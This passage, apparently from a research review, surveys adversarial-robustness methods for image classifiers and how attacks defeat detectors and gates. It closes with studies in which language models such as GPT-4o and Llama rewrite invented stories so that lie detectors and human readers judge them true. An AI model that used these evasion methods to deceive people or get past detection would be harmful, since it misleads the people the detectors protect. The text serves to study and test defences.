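
| CIFAR-100 system | Clean accuracy | Change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Change |
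|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-data model alone | 75.22% | | 42.67% | |
| Adaptive-smoothing gate | 85.21% | +9.99 | 38.72% | −3.95 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | +7.86 | 41.80% | −0.87 |

MixedNUTS loses 0.11 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it gains, and the gate loses 0.40. The gate is 2.13 points more accurate than MixedNUTS on clean pictures but 3.08 points less accurate on attacked ones. If all errors are equally serious, the gate therefore makes fewer errors overall as long as fewer than about 41% of inputs are attacked. A designer could also combine the two methods.

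The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where MixedNUTS removed 28.5% and 12.1% of the attack-data model's errors on clean data, while errors under attack rose by 4.7% and 2.6%. Prediction can take as little as 25% more computation, because the clean-data network can be much smaller than the attack-data network.

Bai and colleagues also made the comparison with TRADES fairer by training a larger TRADES network that matched the pair in parameters and computation. It did no better than the smaller TRADES network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but they kept the old training settings and suspect that these did not suit the larger network. Extra size therefore doesn't help automatically, though a well-tuned large network might still close some of the gap.

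### Training the two models together

MixedNUTS leaves both networks unchanged, whereas *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* describes training the two networks further as one system. Each network is itself a mixture of experts, with several sub-networks (the experts) and a router that selects which of them handles each input. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each network had four ResNet-18 experts, and the router used only the one it ranked highest.

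Ordinary adversarial training worked badly on such a network. An attack could make the router switch to an expert that training had neglected, and during one run clean accuracy suddenly fell by more than 20 points. The researchers therefore added a term that penalises the second-ranked expert when its output on an altered picture differs from its output on the original:

loss = J(θ, x + δ, y) + β · D( f₂(x + δ), f₂(x) )

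Here f₂ is that expert's output and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in TRADES. The network trained stably with β = 6. At β = 9 its accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes, because an expert can reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same output for every image.

The researchers mixed this robust network with an ordinarily trained one at a constant α and derived a certified radius for the mixture:

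r = min over k ≠ y of [ (lead of y over k) − (1 − α)/α ] / Σᵢ [ 2tᵢ + aᵢ(x) · (Lᵢ,y + Lᵢ,k) ]

The lead is that of the robust network, aᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, tᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of that weight, and the L terms are the expert's Lipschitz constants for the two classes. The numerator is the same as for any fixed mixture, and the denominator adds the router's contribution. With a lead of 0.9, α = 0.7, expert constants of 4 and four router weights with constants of 0.5 each, the radius is 0.039, compared with 0.059 if the router's weights never changed.

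The formula doesn't certify the networks in the experiments. Nobody knows their Lipschitz constants, and a router that uses only the top expert can switch abruptly from one expert to another, which no finite Lipschitz constant allows. But the formula does suggest improving the pair by increasing the robust network's lead, which increases the radius without raising α.

Joint training aims to produce that larger lead. It starts from the two trained networks and alternates between two updates on each batch. The first attacks the robust network with PGD and updates that network using the loss above. The second updates both networks to reduce the mixture's ordinary loss on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, at α = 0.7, the average margin rose for every class, with increases ranging from 1.25% for ships to 14.42% for dogs.

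### Why the PGD figures are too high

The ordinary network in this pair had never trained on attacked pictures, yet its accuracy was 52.54% under 50-step PGD, which normally brings an undefended ResNet-18 close to zero. The same network scored 14.25% under AutoAttack and 3.11% when the researchers aimed PGD at the experts alone. An attack on the whole network should do at least as much damage as an attack on part of it, so the first attack must have missed many alterations that fool the network. This is probably because the router switches abruptly between experts, which interrupts the gradients. Replacing the switch with a smooth average during the attack lowered the PGD accuracy only to 46.02%.

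The same problem affects the pair's results. The researchers attacked the whole mixture, the robust network alone and the ordinary network alone, then tested the mixture on each set of altered pictures. The last column of the table gives the lowest of the three AutoAttack results. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Pair at α = 0.7 | Clean | PGD on the whole pair | AutoAttack on the whole pair | Lowest under AutoAttack |
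|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before joint training | 89.81% | 67.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 92.29% | 74.62% | 54.55% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, before | 80.74% | 53.11% | 51.27% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, after | 84.91% | 57.39% | 52.91% | 28.82% |

The last column is the safest guide, but even its figures may be too high, because an attacker could choose the best of the three attacks for each picture. On CIFAR-10, joint training still brought a large improvement, close to the level of the smaller gated pair. On TinyImageNet, attacked accuracy rose by only 2 points, although clean accuracy rose by 4. Some of the gains may come from training the networks for longer.

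### Letting the models judge themselves

A system can also choose one model's answer instead of averaging. *Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each of several sub-models two output heads. The prediction head produces class probabilities, and the confidence head estimates the probability that the prediction head has given to the correct class. The system uses the answer of the sub-model with the highest estimate.

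This number differs from ordinary softmax confidence. If a sub-model gives an attacked image of a cat a probability of 0.99 for dog and 0.01 for cat, its softmax confidence is 0.99, but the target for its confidence head is 0.01. A well-trained head would therefore keep the sub-model's wrong prediction from being used.

Cui and colleagues proved that choosing the best sub-model for each input is at least as accurate as a majority vote. A majority can be right only if some sub-model is right, and the others can outvote a single correct sub-model. As with the perfect gate, identifying the best sub-model requires the true label, so the method's accuracy in practice depends on how accurate the confidence heads are.

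Training has two phases. In the first, the program attacks every sub-model with PGD and shows each altered picture to all of them. The confidence heads learn from the probabilities that the prediction heads give to the correct class. The prediction heads learn through a smooth version of the minimum loss:

J_soft = −σ · ln Σⱼ exp( −Jⱼ/σ )

This assigns each picture mainly to the sub-model that handles it best. If two sub-models have losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and σ is 0.5, the first receives 83% of the training signal and the second 17%. A strict minimum would give the first sub-model the whole signal, and one sub-model could end up doing all the learning.

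The second phase attacks the whole system. At every step, the attack targets whichever sub-model currently has the highest confidence. It can therefore find alterations that fool all the sub-models, even if they are not the worst for any one of them.

Cui and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with small ResNet-20 networks. At a budget of 0.03, close to the usual one, its accuracy was 80.2% on clean pictures and 47.8% under 50-step PGD. The best of four earlier ensemble methods reached 41.1% under the same attack. When the attack also targeted the confidence heads, the system's accuracy fell only to 45.6%. However, they did not use AutoAttack in this comparison, and abrupt switching between sub-models could make PGD miss attacks that would work, as happened with the router.

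All of these sub-models train on attacked pictures, so none of them is a clean-data model. A clean-data model could have a confidence head, but the head would have to output low confidence on attacked pictures, so it would need to detect manipulation, as the gate does. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) makes the related point for text classifiers that a component that assigns weights must itself be robust, or it may favour the less robust models.

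### Choosing a model at random

An attacker who knows exactly which classifier will run can prepare for it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proposed choosing one of two classifiers at random for each input. They treated defence as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. For any fixed classifier in this game, some random mixture has a lower worst-case error. The mixture combines that classifier with a second one that performs best against the optimal attack on the first.

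Their training method follows the same idea. The developer trains the first model adversarially, generates attacks against it, and trains the second model on the attacked pictures. In their experiments, the system used the first model with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the system reached 55% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 80% on clean pictures, compared with 42% and 83% for adversarial training alone.

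Pinot and colleagues had adapted PGD to the random choice between the two models by making it raise their average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can fail even on very simple classifiers. Suppose an input has two values, both 0.9. The first model is right while the first value stays positive, and the second model is right while the second value does. The attacker can move the input by a distance of 1. Lowering either value by 1 fools one model, so the system fails half the time. But the gradient of the average loss points diagonally, so the adapted attack lowers both values by only 0.71 and leaves both positive. It fools neither model, and the system appears perfectly robust.

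Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the models one at a time, starting with the most probable. It finds the smallest change that crosses that model's decision boundary, adds it to the alteration built so far, and scales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new alteration only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC will find a successful alteration if one exists and every model classifies the original input correctly.

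Against a pair of ResNet-20 networks trained by Pinot's method on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| System | Attack | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | PGD on the average loss | 61.10% |
| Random pair | Same, with ten random restarts | 62.95% |
| Random pair | ARC | 40.71% |
| First model alone | PGD | 45.66% |

The restarts made the attack slightly weaker because they made it better at optimizing the wrong objective. Under ARC, the pair did worse than its first member alone for every network design and dataset in the main comparisons, so the best policy was to always use the first model.

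### When a random choice can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the exact condition for two models. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates under attack. Let q be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either model but cannot fool both with the same alteration. A random choice beats the better model only if q is larger than the difference between e₁ and e₂. The best odds are then always 50/50, and the error rate is

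e = (e₁ + e₂ − q) / 2

With error rates of 50% and 54% and a q of 10%, the random pair has an error rate of 47%. If q is 3%, the designer should use the first model alone. Probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.2 are never the only best choice.

The condition rules out choosing at random between the models in a typical pair of one clean-data and one attack-data model. If the clean-data model can always be fooled and its partner has an attacked accuracy of 53.09%, choosing between them with equal probability would give an attacked accuracy between 26.5% and 50%, depending on how often one alteration fools both. Even the upper figure is below what the attack-data model achieves alone. Unlike an average of probabilities, a random choice doesn't depend on how confident the attack-data model is.

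Random choice works better with several robust models. In BARRE, Dbouk and Shanbhag's repaired method, each new network starts from the previous one's parameters and trains on attacks against the whole random system, including the new network. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE reached 83.54% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under the ARC attack, compared with 80.96% and 48.72% for one adversarially trained network. Drawing at random from four independently trained robust networks already gave 51.43% under ARC, so most of the gain in robustness came without BARRE's training method. Each prediction uses only one network, but the system must store all four.

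These figures assume the attacker gets one attempt. If a picture fools one of two equally likely models, an attacker who submits it twice will succeed at least once 75% of the time.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in how much they have to learn from attacks.

| Method | What it learns | Training cost | Attack data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | Three parameters and α | One attack on a small set, then a search lasting seconds | A small held-out set | Margin lemma, where the transformed margin is known to hold |
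| Joint training of two mixtures of experts | All parameters of both networks | Adversarial training plus a clean update on every batch | Throughout training | A certified radius, but only with known constants and a smooth router |
| Synergy-of-Experts | All sub-models and their confidence heads | Attacks on every sub-model, then on the whole system | Throughout training | None for the trained system |
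| Random choice with BARRE | All networks and the odds of using each | One adversarial training run per network | Throughout training | No worse than the best member if the odds are optimal, but no certified radius |

MixedNUTS is the natural starting point for a designer who already has a good model of each kind. It needs the least computation, it was evaluated with AutoAttack, and either model can be replaced, although a new attack-data model requires a new search. Joint training may be worth the extra computation when the attack-data model's margins are too small for any transformation to separate its correct answers from its mistakes.

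## Attacks on the gate and the limits of detecting manipulation

A gate gives an attacker one more network to fool. If the gate classifies an altered picture as clean, the prediction comes from the clean-data model, which is easily fooled, and the attacker never has to fool the attack-data model.

With white-box access, an attacker can search for such a picture directly, because the gate's gradient shows how to change each colour value to lower α. The attacker may not need to push α all the way to zero. In the earlier example of the attacked cat, the attack-data model scored "cat" 0.77 higher than "dog", while the clean-data model scored "dog" 0.98 higher than "cat". The system's answer therefore changes to "dog" once the attacker lowers α from 0.9 to below 0.56.

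### Ten detectors that failed

Bai and colleagues adapted their gate from the detector of Metzen and colleagues, and such detectors have often failed against attackers who know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from seven papers, including Metzen's, using a strong iterative attack. The attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier assign it a chosen wrong class.

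They first ran this attack on the classifier alone, as someone unaware of the detector would. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. The two researchers then designed an attack for each detector and defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and the other two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

For several of these attacks, they merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial". The logit of that class is

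(D(x) + 1) · (highest logit of the ordinary classes)

where D(x) is the detector's own logit, which is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If D is 0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 times the highest ordinary one, and the merged network answers "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra logit is only half as large and an ordinary class wins. An attacker who makes the merged network answer "dog" for a picture of a cat has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector at once, using a standard attack program.

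Metzen's detector caught 99% of weak attacks in these tests. Against the stronger attack, made without knowledge of the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of clean pictures. The attack on the merged network defeated the detector completely. It had to alter the pictures 34% more than an attack with no detector present, but people still couldn't see the changes.

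Keeping the detector secret helped little. The researchers trained two detectors on separate halves of the training data and attacked one. The altered pictures fooled the other detector 84% of the time, and 98% when the attacker accepted somewhat larger changes.

However, they trained Metzen's detector on a fixed set of attacks, whereas Metzen's hardened version and Bai and colleagues' gate were trained on attacks aimed at the detector itself. The ordinary version's failure shows why such training is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient.

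Some detectors relied on signs that had little to do with manipulation. One worked on handwritten digits because the pixels around the edge of a clean image are nearly always exactly zero, while attacks leave small values there. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and on them the detector found no difference between clean and altered pictures. Another detector measured how typical a picture's internal features were of its predicted class, but on CIFAR-10 the altered picture looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

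The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures altered by the first attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss so that the attack had to fool many copies of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it had to alter the pictures about five times as much as an attack on an undefended network, though the changes remained invisible. Testing with only the first attack would have made the detector seem fairly robust.

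### Combining weak detectors

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of detectors with different weaknesses, where each detector might catch attacks that the others missed. Attackers who knew about the combinations defeated all three.

One combination was feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions for a picture with its predictions for two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, and flags the picture if they differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling clean digits and pictures from weakly attacked ones. He and colleagues ran their attack on the original and smoothed versions together, and checked each candidate picture against the full detector. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded for every picture they tried. The average difference score was 0.168 for their altered pictures, lower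 than the 0.225 for the unaltered ones.

Another combined system used three detectors that different teams had designed independently: Metzen's, one that examines the picture itself, and one that measures how typical the features in the network's last hidden layer are. It raised an alarm if any of the three did. The attacker had to alter the picture 60% more than against an undefended network, but the alteration was again too small for people to see.

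The detectors had not caught one another's misses because they shared weaknesses. Pictures altered to get past Metzen's detector also got past the detector that examines the picture 51% of the time, and past the one that measures typical features 92% of the time. Pictures altered to get past the typical-features detector got past the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The three were therefore not interchangeable, but one attack could still get past all of them.

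A gated pair is also a combination, but one of its components, the attack-data model, withstands attacks on its own. In the systems of He and colleagues, an attacker who defeats every detector faces only an ordinary classifier. An attacker who fools the gate in a pair still faces the attack-data model, though that model gives less protection the further the gate can reduce its weight.

### What a robust detector would imply

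The failures so far could be due to bad designs, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. It considers a classifier that can also answer "reject". Such a detector is robust on a picture if it classifies the original correctly and, for every alteration within ε, either rejects the altered picture or classifies it correctly.

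Anyone who had such a detector could use it to build an ordinary classifier that is robust to alterations half as large:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the pictures within ε/2 of the input for one that it does not reject, and use the class it gives that picture.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. The search in the second step always finds a picture the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered picture. Any other picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered one, and so within ε of the original. The detector never gives a wrong class within that distance, so it classifies whatever the search finds as a cat.

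In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified picture within ε/2 of it. A reject option therefore lets a classifier withstand alterations at most about twice as large.

The constructed classifier is impractical because searching every picture in the neighbourhood would take far too long. This is the weak point of the argument, since a slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation at prediction time to improve robustness, and that the evidence suggests the limit is data. The construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, so a very robust detector would amount to a breakthrough in robust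 classification from the same training set.

Limits proved for classifiers also apply to detectors. On an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% attacked accuracy when the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.06. By the same construction, the same limit applies to a detector with 99% clean accuracy when the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.12.

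### Checking claims of near-perfect detection

The theorem gives a quick test for published claims. The share of pictures on which a detector is robust is at least

100% − clean error − false alarms − missed attacks

and a slow classifier would have at least that attacked accuracy at half the budget. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was more robust than the best that anyone had trained. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed at least 80% at a budget of 26/255, while the best available classifier managed 44% at 13/255. A detector for handwritten digits claimed 74% at a budget so large that it exceeded the average distance from one digit to the nearest different digit. An attacker with that budget could often simply replace a 3 with an 8.

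None of this proves a claim false, and a detector could in principle be a breakthrough. But most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them. Where the robustness was mathematically proven, the figures matched the theorem closely. One certified classifier was 39% accurate at 4/255, and one certified detector was 37% accurate at 8/255.

The test also applies to a gate, since a designer could use it as a detector by rejecting every picture with a high α. Suppose a clean-data model has 95.28% clean accuracy, and its gate raises false alarms on 5% of clean pictures and misses 5% of attacks at 8/255. Together they would be robust on at least 85% of pictures, which implies a slow classifier with 85% attacked accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier that Tramèr cited reached about 79%. Robust training has improved since, so 85% no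 longer looks impossible, but building such a gate would probably take comparable advances in data and training.

### Training the detector on attacks against itself

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) describes RADAR, a method that trains only the detector adversarially and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each batch of clean images, RADAR makes altered copies meant to fool both networks, then updates the detector to tell the copies from the originals.

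The attack has to mislead the classifier and keep the picture from looking suspicious, but a change that helps with the first goal may hurt the second. It therefore uses orthogonal PGD, which works on one goal at each step and removes any part of that step that would affect the other.

Before this training, the detectors were perfect against ordinary PGD and nearly useless against orthogonal PGD. Their score was the probability that a detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-10, the average was 1.00 under ordinary PGD and 0.13 under orthogonal PGD, so the detectors usually rated the orthogonal attacks as less suspicious than clean pictures. Training raised the orthogonal average to 0.98. With the detection threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures, at most 5% of orthogonal attacks on CIFAR-10 then succeeded at a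 budget of 16/255.

One of Lapid and colleagues' pairs had a classifier with 94.00% clean accuracy and a detector that missed practically no attacks. Clean errors account for 6% of pictures and false alarms for 5%, so the pair is robust on at least 89%. A slow classifier built from this pair would have 89% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached 74.97% at that budget using 50 million generated pictures, while Lapid and colleagues trained their detectors on 70% of the ordinary training set.

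Their own measurements give a second reason for doubt. A larger budget includes every alteration that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the worst attack can't rise as the budget grows. Yet the accuracy they measured rose from 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031), and at some smaller budgets up to 17% of attacks got through. The attacks at larger budgets must have missed alterations that worked at smaller ones.

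Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss, which had previously fallen to zero within a few steps, now levelled off far above it. They took this as a sign of resilience, but the loss can also level off because the gradients have stopped being informative, as happens with networks trained on single-step attacks. A random-search attack like the one in AutoAttack would help distinguish between these explanations.

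In their favour, the tests used a serious attack, orthogonal PGD, which reduced three of four other recent detectors to 0% at 8/255 in the same comparison. Training a detector on attacks against itself very probably makes it harder to fool, but it is difficult to say how much harder when the method's own developers ran the tests with the attacks they had trained on.

They also write that the method doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the classifier doesn't change. But a system that rejects 5% of clean pictures gives no answer for them, so the loss on clean pictures now comes from the detector's false alarms instead of the classifier's errors.

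### How the gate copes with other attacks

Bai and colleagues knew of the attack on Metzen's detector and argued that two changes protect their gate, which uses features from both models and trains on stronger and more varied attacks. They tested the second change by training three gates for the same pair of models and attacking each in four ways.

In the gray-box attack, PGD uses gradients through both models but not through the gate. The white-box attack and AutoAttack also use the gate's gradients. The last attack is AutoAttack with an added loss that directly rewards a low α. The table gives the results for the smaller CIFAR-100 pair.

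| Gate trained on | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack aimed at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack methods | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The attack-data model alone has 69.17% clean accuracy, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. With the first gate, clean accuracy is nearly 15 points higher, and accuracy under the PGD attack used in its training is less than 1 point lower. But accuracy falls by more than 9 points when the same attack can use the gate's gradients, and under AutoAttack it is 13 points below that of the attack-data model alone.

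Training on AutoAttack's methods reduces that last loss to 4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3 points. The gate is therefore much more robust to attacks like those it was trained on than to others. Metzen and colleagues had found the same for detectors.

On CIFAR-10 the choice of training attack mattered less. With all three gates, accuracy stayed above 56% under white-box PGD. Under AutoAttack it fell to between 40.02% and 42.78%, at least 10 points below the attack-data model alone, so training the gate on stronger attacks doesn't remove its weakness.

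Aiming AutoAttack at the gate made little difference, lowering the accuracy of the best CIFAR-100 gate by 0.14 points. Ordinary AutoAttack already uses the gate's gradients, so the additional loss may have added little. The result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a single attack designed by the people defending the gate. Against the first gate, that attack did slightly less damage than ordinary AutoAttack, so it can't be the strongest possible attack. The detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to fool had also survived the first attack designed for it.

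*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, made AutoAttack the standard test but invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as possibly too high. Bai and colleagues cite a flagged CIFAR-10 defence whose accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under an attack designed for it.

There is less evidence about kinds of attack the gate has never seen. The two AutoAttack methods left out of the training rarely succeed on a picture where the others fail, so testing on them hardly shows whether the gate generalises.

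A better test would change the kind of alteration. OODRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues, evaluates models on attacks that differ from those in their training. According to Bai and colleagues, their mixed classifier was the most robust of the many models evaluated, and did better than its own attack-data model. This is encouraging, particularly because other researchers ran the tests. But an unfamiliar attack is a different threat from one designed by an attacker who has studied the gate.

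### A floor under the weight

The most dependable safeguard is the lower limit on α that Bai and colleagues set in their stronger systems, because the margin lemma holds at that limit even if an attacker controls the gate completely. With the smallest limit they use, 0.815, the system keeps the attack-data model's answer whenever that model's margin is above 0.23.

A floor also makes the system easier to test. An evaluator can attack the attack-data model alone, looking for the alteration to each picture that gives the smallest margin, and measure the share of pictures on which the model is still right by more than 0.23. If the attack finds the true minimum, the gated system's accuracy can't fall below that share under any attack within the budget. The evaluator still has to trust that the attack found the minimum, but attacking one adversarially trained network is a much better understood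 problem than attacking three networks at once.

The floor reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the clean-data model can no longer correct the attack-data model's more confident mistakes. With a floor of 0.815, the system would misclassify the deer in the earlier example as a horse. On CIFAR-100, one of the stronger systems gained 10 points of clean accuracy despite its floor, so most of the benefit remained. A designer who expects attackers to study the gate can raise the floor further without retraining.

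## How rewriting defeats detectors of lies and false news

The gates described so far work on pictures, where a clean-data model can be about 95% accurate. Lie detectors are much less accurate, even on unaltered text. Attackers also have more freedom with text, because a language model can reword a whole statement without changing its story.

### Training a lie detector

Developers train a lie detector on statements that they know, or think they know, to be true or false. They convert each text into numbers, fit a classifier to most of the texts and test it on the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues took autobiographical stories from Hippocorpus, a collection of 5,047 true and invented accounts. They trained on 4,542 and tested on the other 505, of which 262 were invented.

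Their simpler classifier, a word-count model, uses only how often each of 321 words and short phrases occurs in a story. The most informative included "ago", "year" and "recent". This model classified 64% of the unaltered test stories correctly. The other classifier was FLAN-T5, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. The researchers fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the labelled stories, and it reached 78%. Both are clean-data models because their training included no rewritten stories.

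Such results are typical. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 classifiers, covering 97 datasets and 25 years of research. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half of the statements are lies.

People are often no better than chance at detecting lies. Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini, in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, compared people and machines on the same 62 interviews. Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%, while the best machine-learning method reached 77.3%. Giving a person the final decision doesn't seem to help, since Monaro (2026), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that human involvement either reduced the accuracy of a detector's predictions or made no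 difference.

Newer methods have brought little improvement. In the meta-analysis, transformer-based models did 3.5 points better than simpler statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without fine-tuning, did about a point worse than the statistical models. Trained people who score statements by hand against a list of criteria also reach about 70%.

The data may be a bigger obstacle than the models. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In the collection reused most often, the genuine hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier can score well by telling the two sources apart.

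A detector that has learned patterns specific to one collection of texts may fail on another. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model ModernBERT on Hippocorpus. It classified 78% of the held-out stories correctly. On unaltered texts from four other collections, including hotel reviews and courtroom testimony, its accuracy was between 51% and 59%.

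### Rewriting for a particular target

In the first of two experiments, Kleinberg and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4-turbo, rewrite the invented stories to seem truthful to people. The word-count model stayed at 64%. The fine-tuned model dropped from 78% to 71%, and the share of lies it caught fell from 80% to 65%. People who rated truthfulness directly found the rewritten lies more believable than the true stories.

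The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-4o, to produce one set of rewrites aimed at human readers and another aimed at the word-count model. For the first set, GPT-4o was told that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. For the second, it was given a description of the word-count model, the ten words and phrases that mattered most to that model, and the probability of truth that the model had assigned to each story. GPT-4o had one try per story and was not given the rewrite's score.

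| Rewriting aimed at | Accuracy of the word-count model | Lies it caught | People judging by detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63% | 77% | At chance |
| The word-count model | 51% | 55% | Better than chance |

In the second row, the word-count model labelled 55% of the lies and 54% of the true stories as deceptive, so its labels gave almost no information about whether a story was true.

The results suggest that a detector is safer when the attacker doesn't know how it works. Attacks made for one image classifier often fool another, but here the rewriting aimed at people had no effect on the word-count model. This protection is unreliable, though, because the fine-tuned model in the first experiment lost 7 points to rewriting also aimed at people.

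It is harder to establish that the rewrites kept the meaning. Kleinberg and colleagues asked 244 people whether each version followed realistically from the summary the invented story was based on. The average rating was 3.85 out of 5 for rewrites aimed at the model and 3.89 for the originals. A summary of two or three sentences leaves out most of a story's details, so this check would miss many small changes. Such changes matter less in lies than in true stories, because a lie is still a lie when its invented details change, but a single invented detail makes a true story partly false.

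### Attackers who can see the detector's response

Pfründer and colleagues compared 330 people with Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, in attacks on their ModernBERT classifier. They gave the attackers several tries and let them see how close they were to succeeding. They had picked Llama because it did better than two other open models at the same task.

Each attacker received a story, shortened to about 500 characters, and tried to rewrite it to reverse the classifier's label without changing the meaning. The rewrite had to be within 20 words of the original length. After every attempt, the attacker saw the new label and the classifier's confidence in it. The attacker stopped when the label changed or after ten attempts.

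The researchers discarded sequences from people who failed the attention checks and sequences in which Llama had shortened a text too much. Raters also compared the rewrites with summaries of the original stories. Llama's rewrites matched the summaries as well as the originals did, but the human rewrites matched them less well, so the researchers removed the 70 with the lowest ratings. This left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

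As a control, they later had Llama paraphrase the same stories once, without any mention of truth or deception. The table shows how often each attacker reversed the label:

| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, one plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

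Llama was also quicker with lies. It reached its best result after 2.4 attempts on average, while people needed 4.2.

The wording of the rewrites helps explain why Llama succeeded in only one direction. According to reality monitoring, a psychological theory, accounts of real events mention more sights, sounds, places and times than invented accounts do, and use fewer words about thinking. People moved their texts closer to this pattern when trying to seem truthful and further from it when trying to seem deceptive, but Llama moved its texts closer in both cases. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks a usable model of how lies sound. However, they attacked only one classifier, so part of the difference could be specific to that classifier.

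The classifier was 48% accurate after the human attacks and 46% accurate after Llama's, but Llama's lies were easier to separate from the truths. Given a random true statement and a random lie, the classifier gave the true one the higher probability of truth 77% of the time after Llama's attacks and 59% of the time after the human ones. A developer could therefore catch many of Llama's lies by requiring a higher probability before accepting a statement as true. But Llama stopped rewriting as soon as the label changed, so with a higher threshold it would have kept going.

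### How the choice of statements affects the figures

The attackers worked only on the 262 of 505 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Pfründer and colleagues set this threshold to make the attacks comparable. If confidence starts at 55%, a drop of 10 points reverses the label and ends the sequence, while a drop of 30 points from 90% does not. Without the threshold, an attacker who happened to receive borderline statements would look much more skilful than one who didn't.

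Before the attack, the classifier's accuracy on these selected statements was 100% by definition. Llama's attacks therefore lowered it from 100% to 46%, rather than from the usual 78%.

The 90.6% figure covers only lies that the classifier caught with at least 80% confidence before rewriting. In the full test set, the classifier misses 17% of lies before any rewriting. It catches others with less than 80% confidence, and those should be easier to get past it. If Llama succeeded with 90.6% of all the lies that the classifier normally catches, about 92% of all lies would pass.

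Selecting the statements with the highest confidence also makes rewriting look more powerful than it is. A classifier's confidence depends partly on chance details of wording, and in these statements the details tend to favour the correct label. Rewriting replaces them with different chance details, so average confidence will fall through regression to the mean, even if the rewriter isn't trying to lower it.

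Plain paraphrases, written without any intent to deceive the classifier, got 35.4% of the lies past it. The fair comparison is with Llama's first deliberate attempt, which succeeded for 53.8%, so trying to deceive the classifier added 18.4 percentage points.

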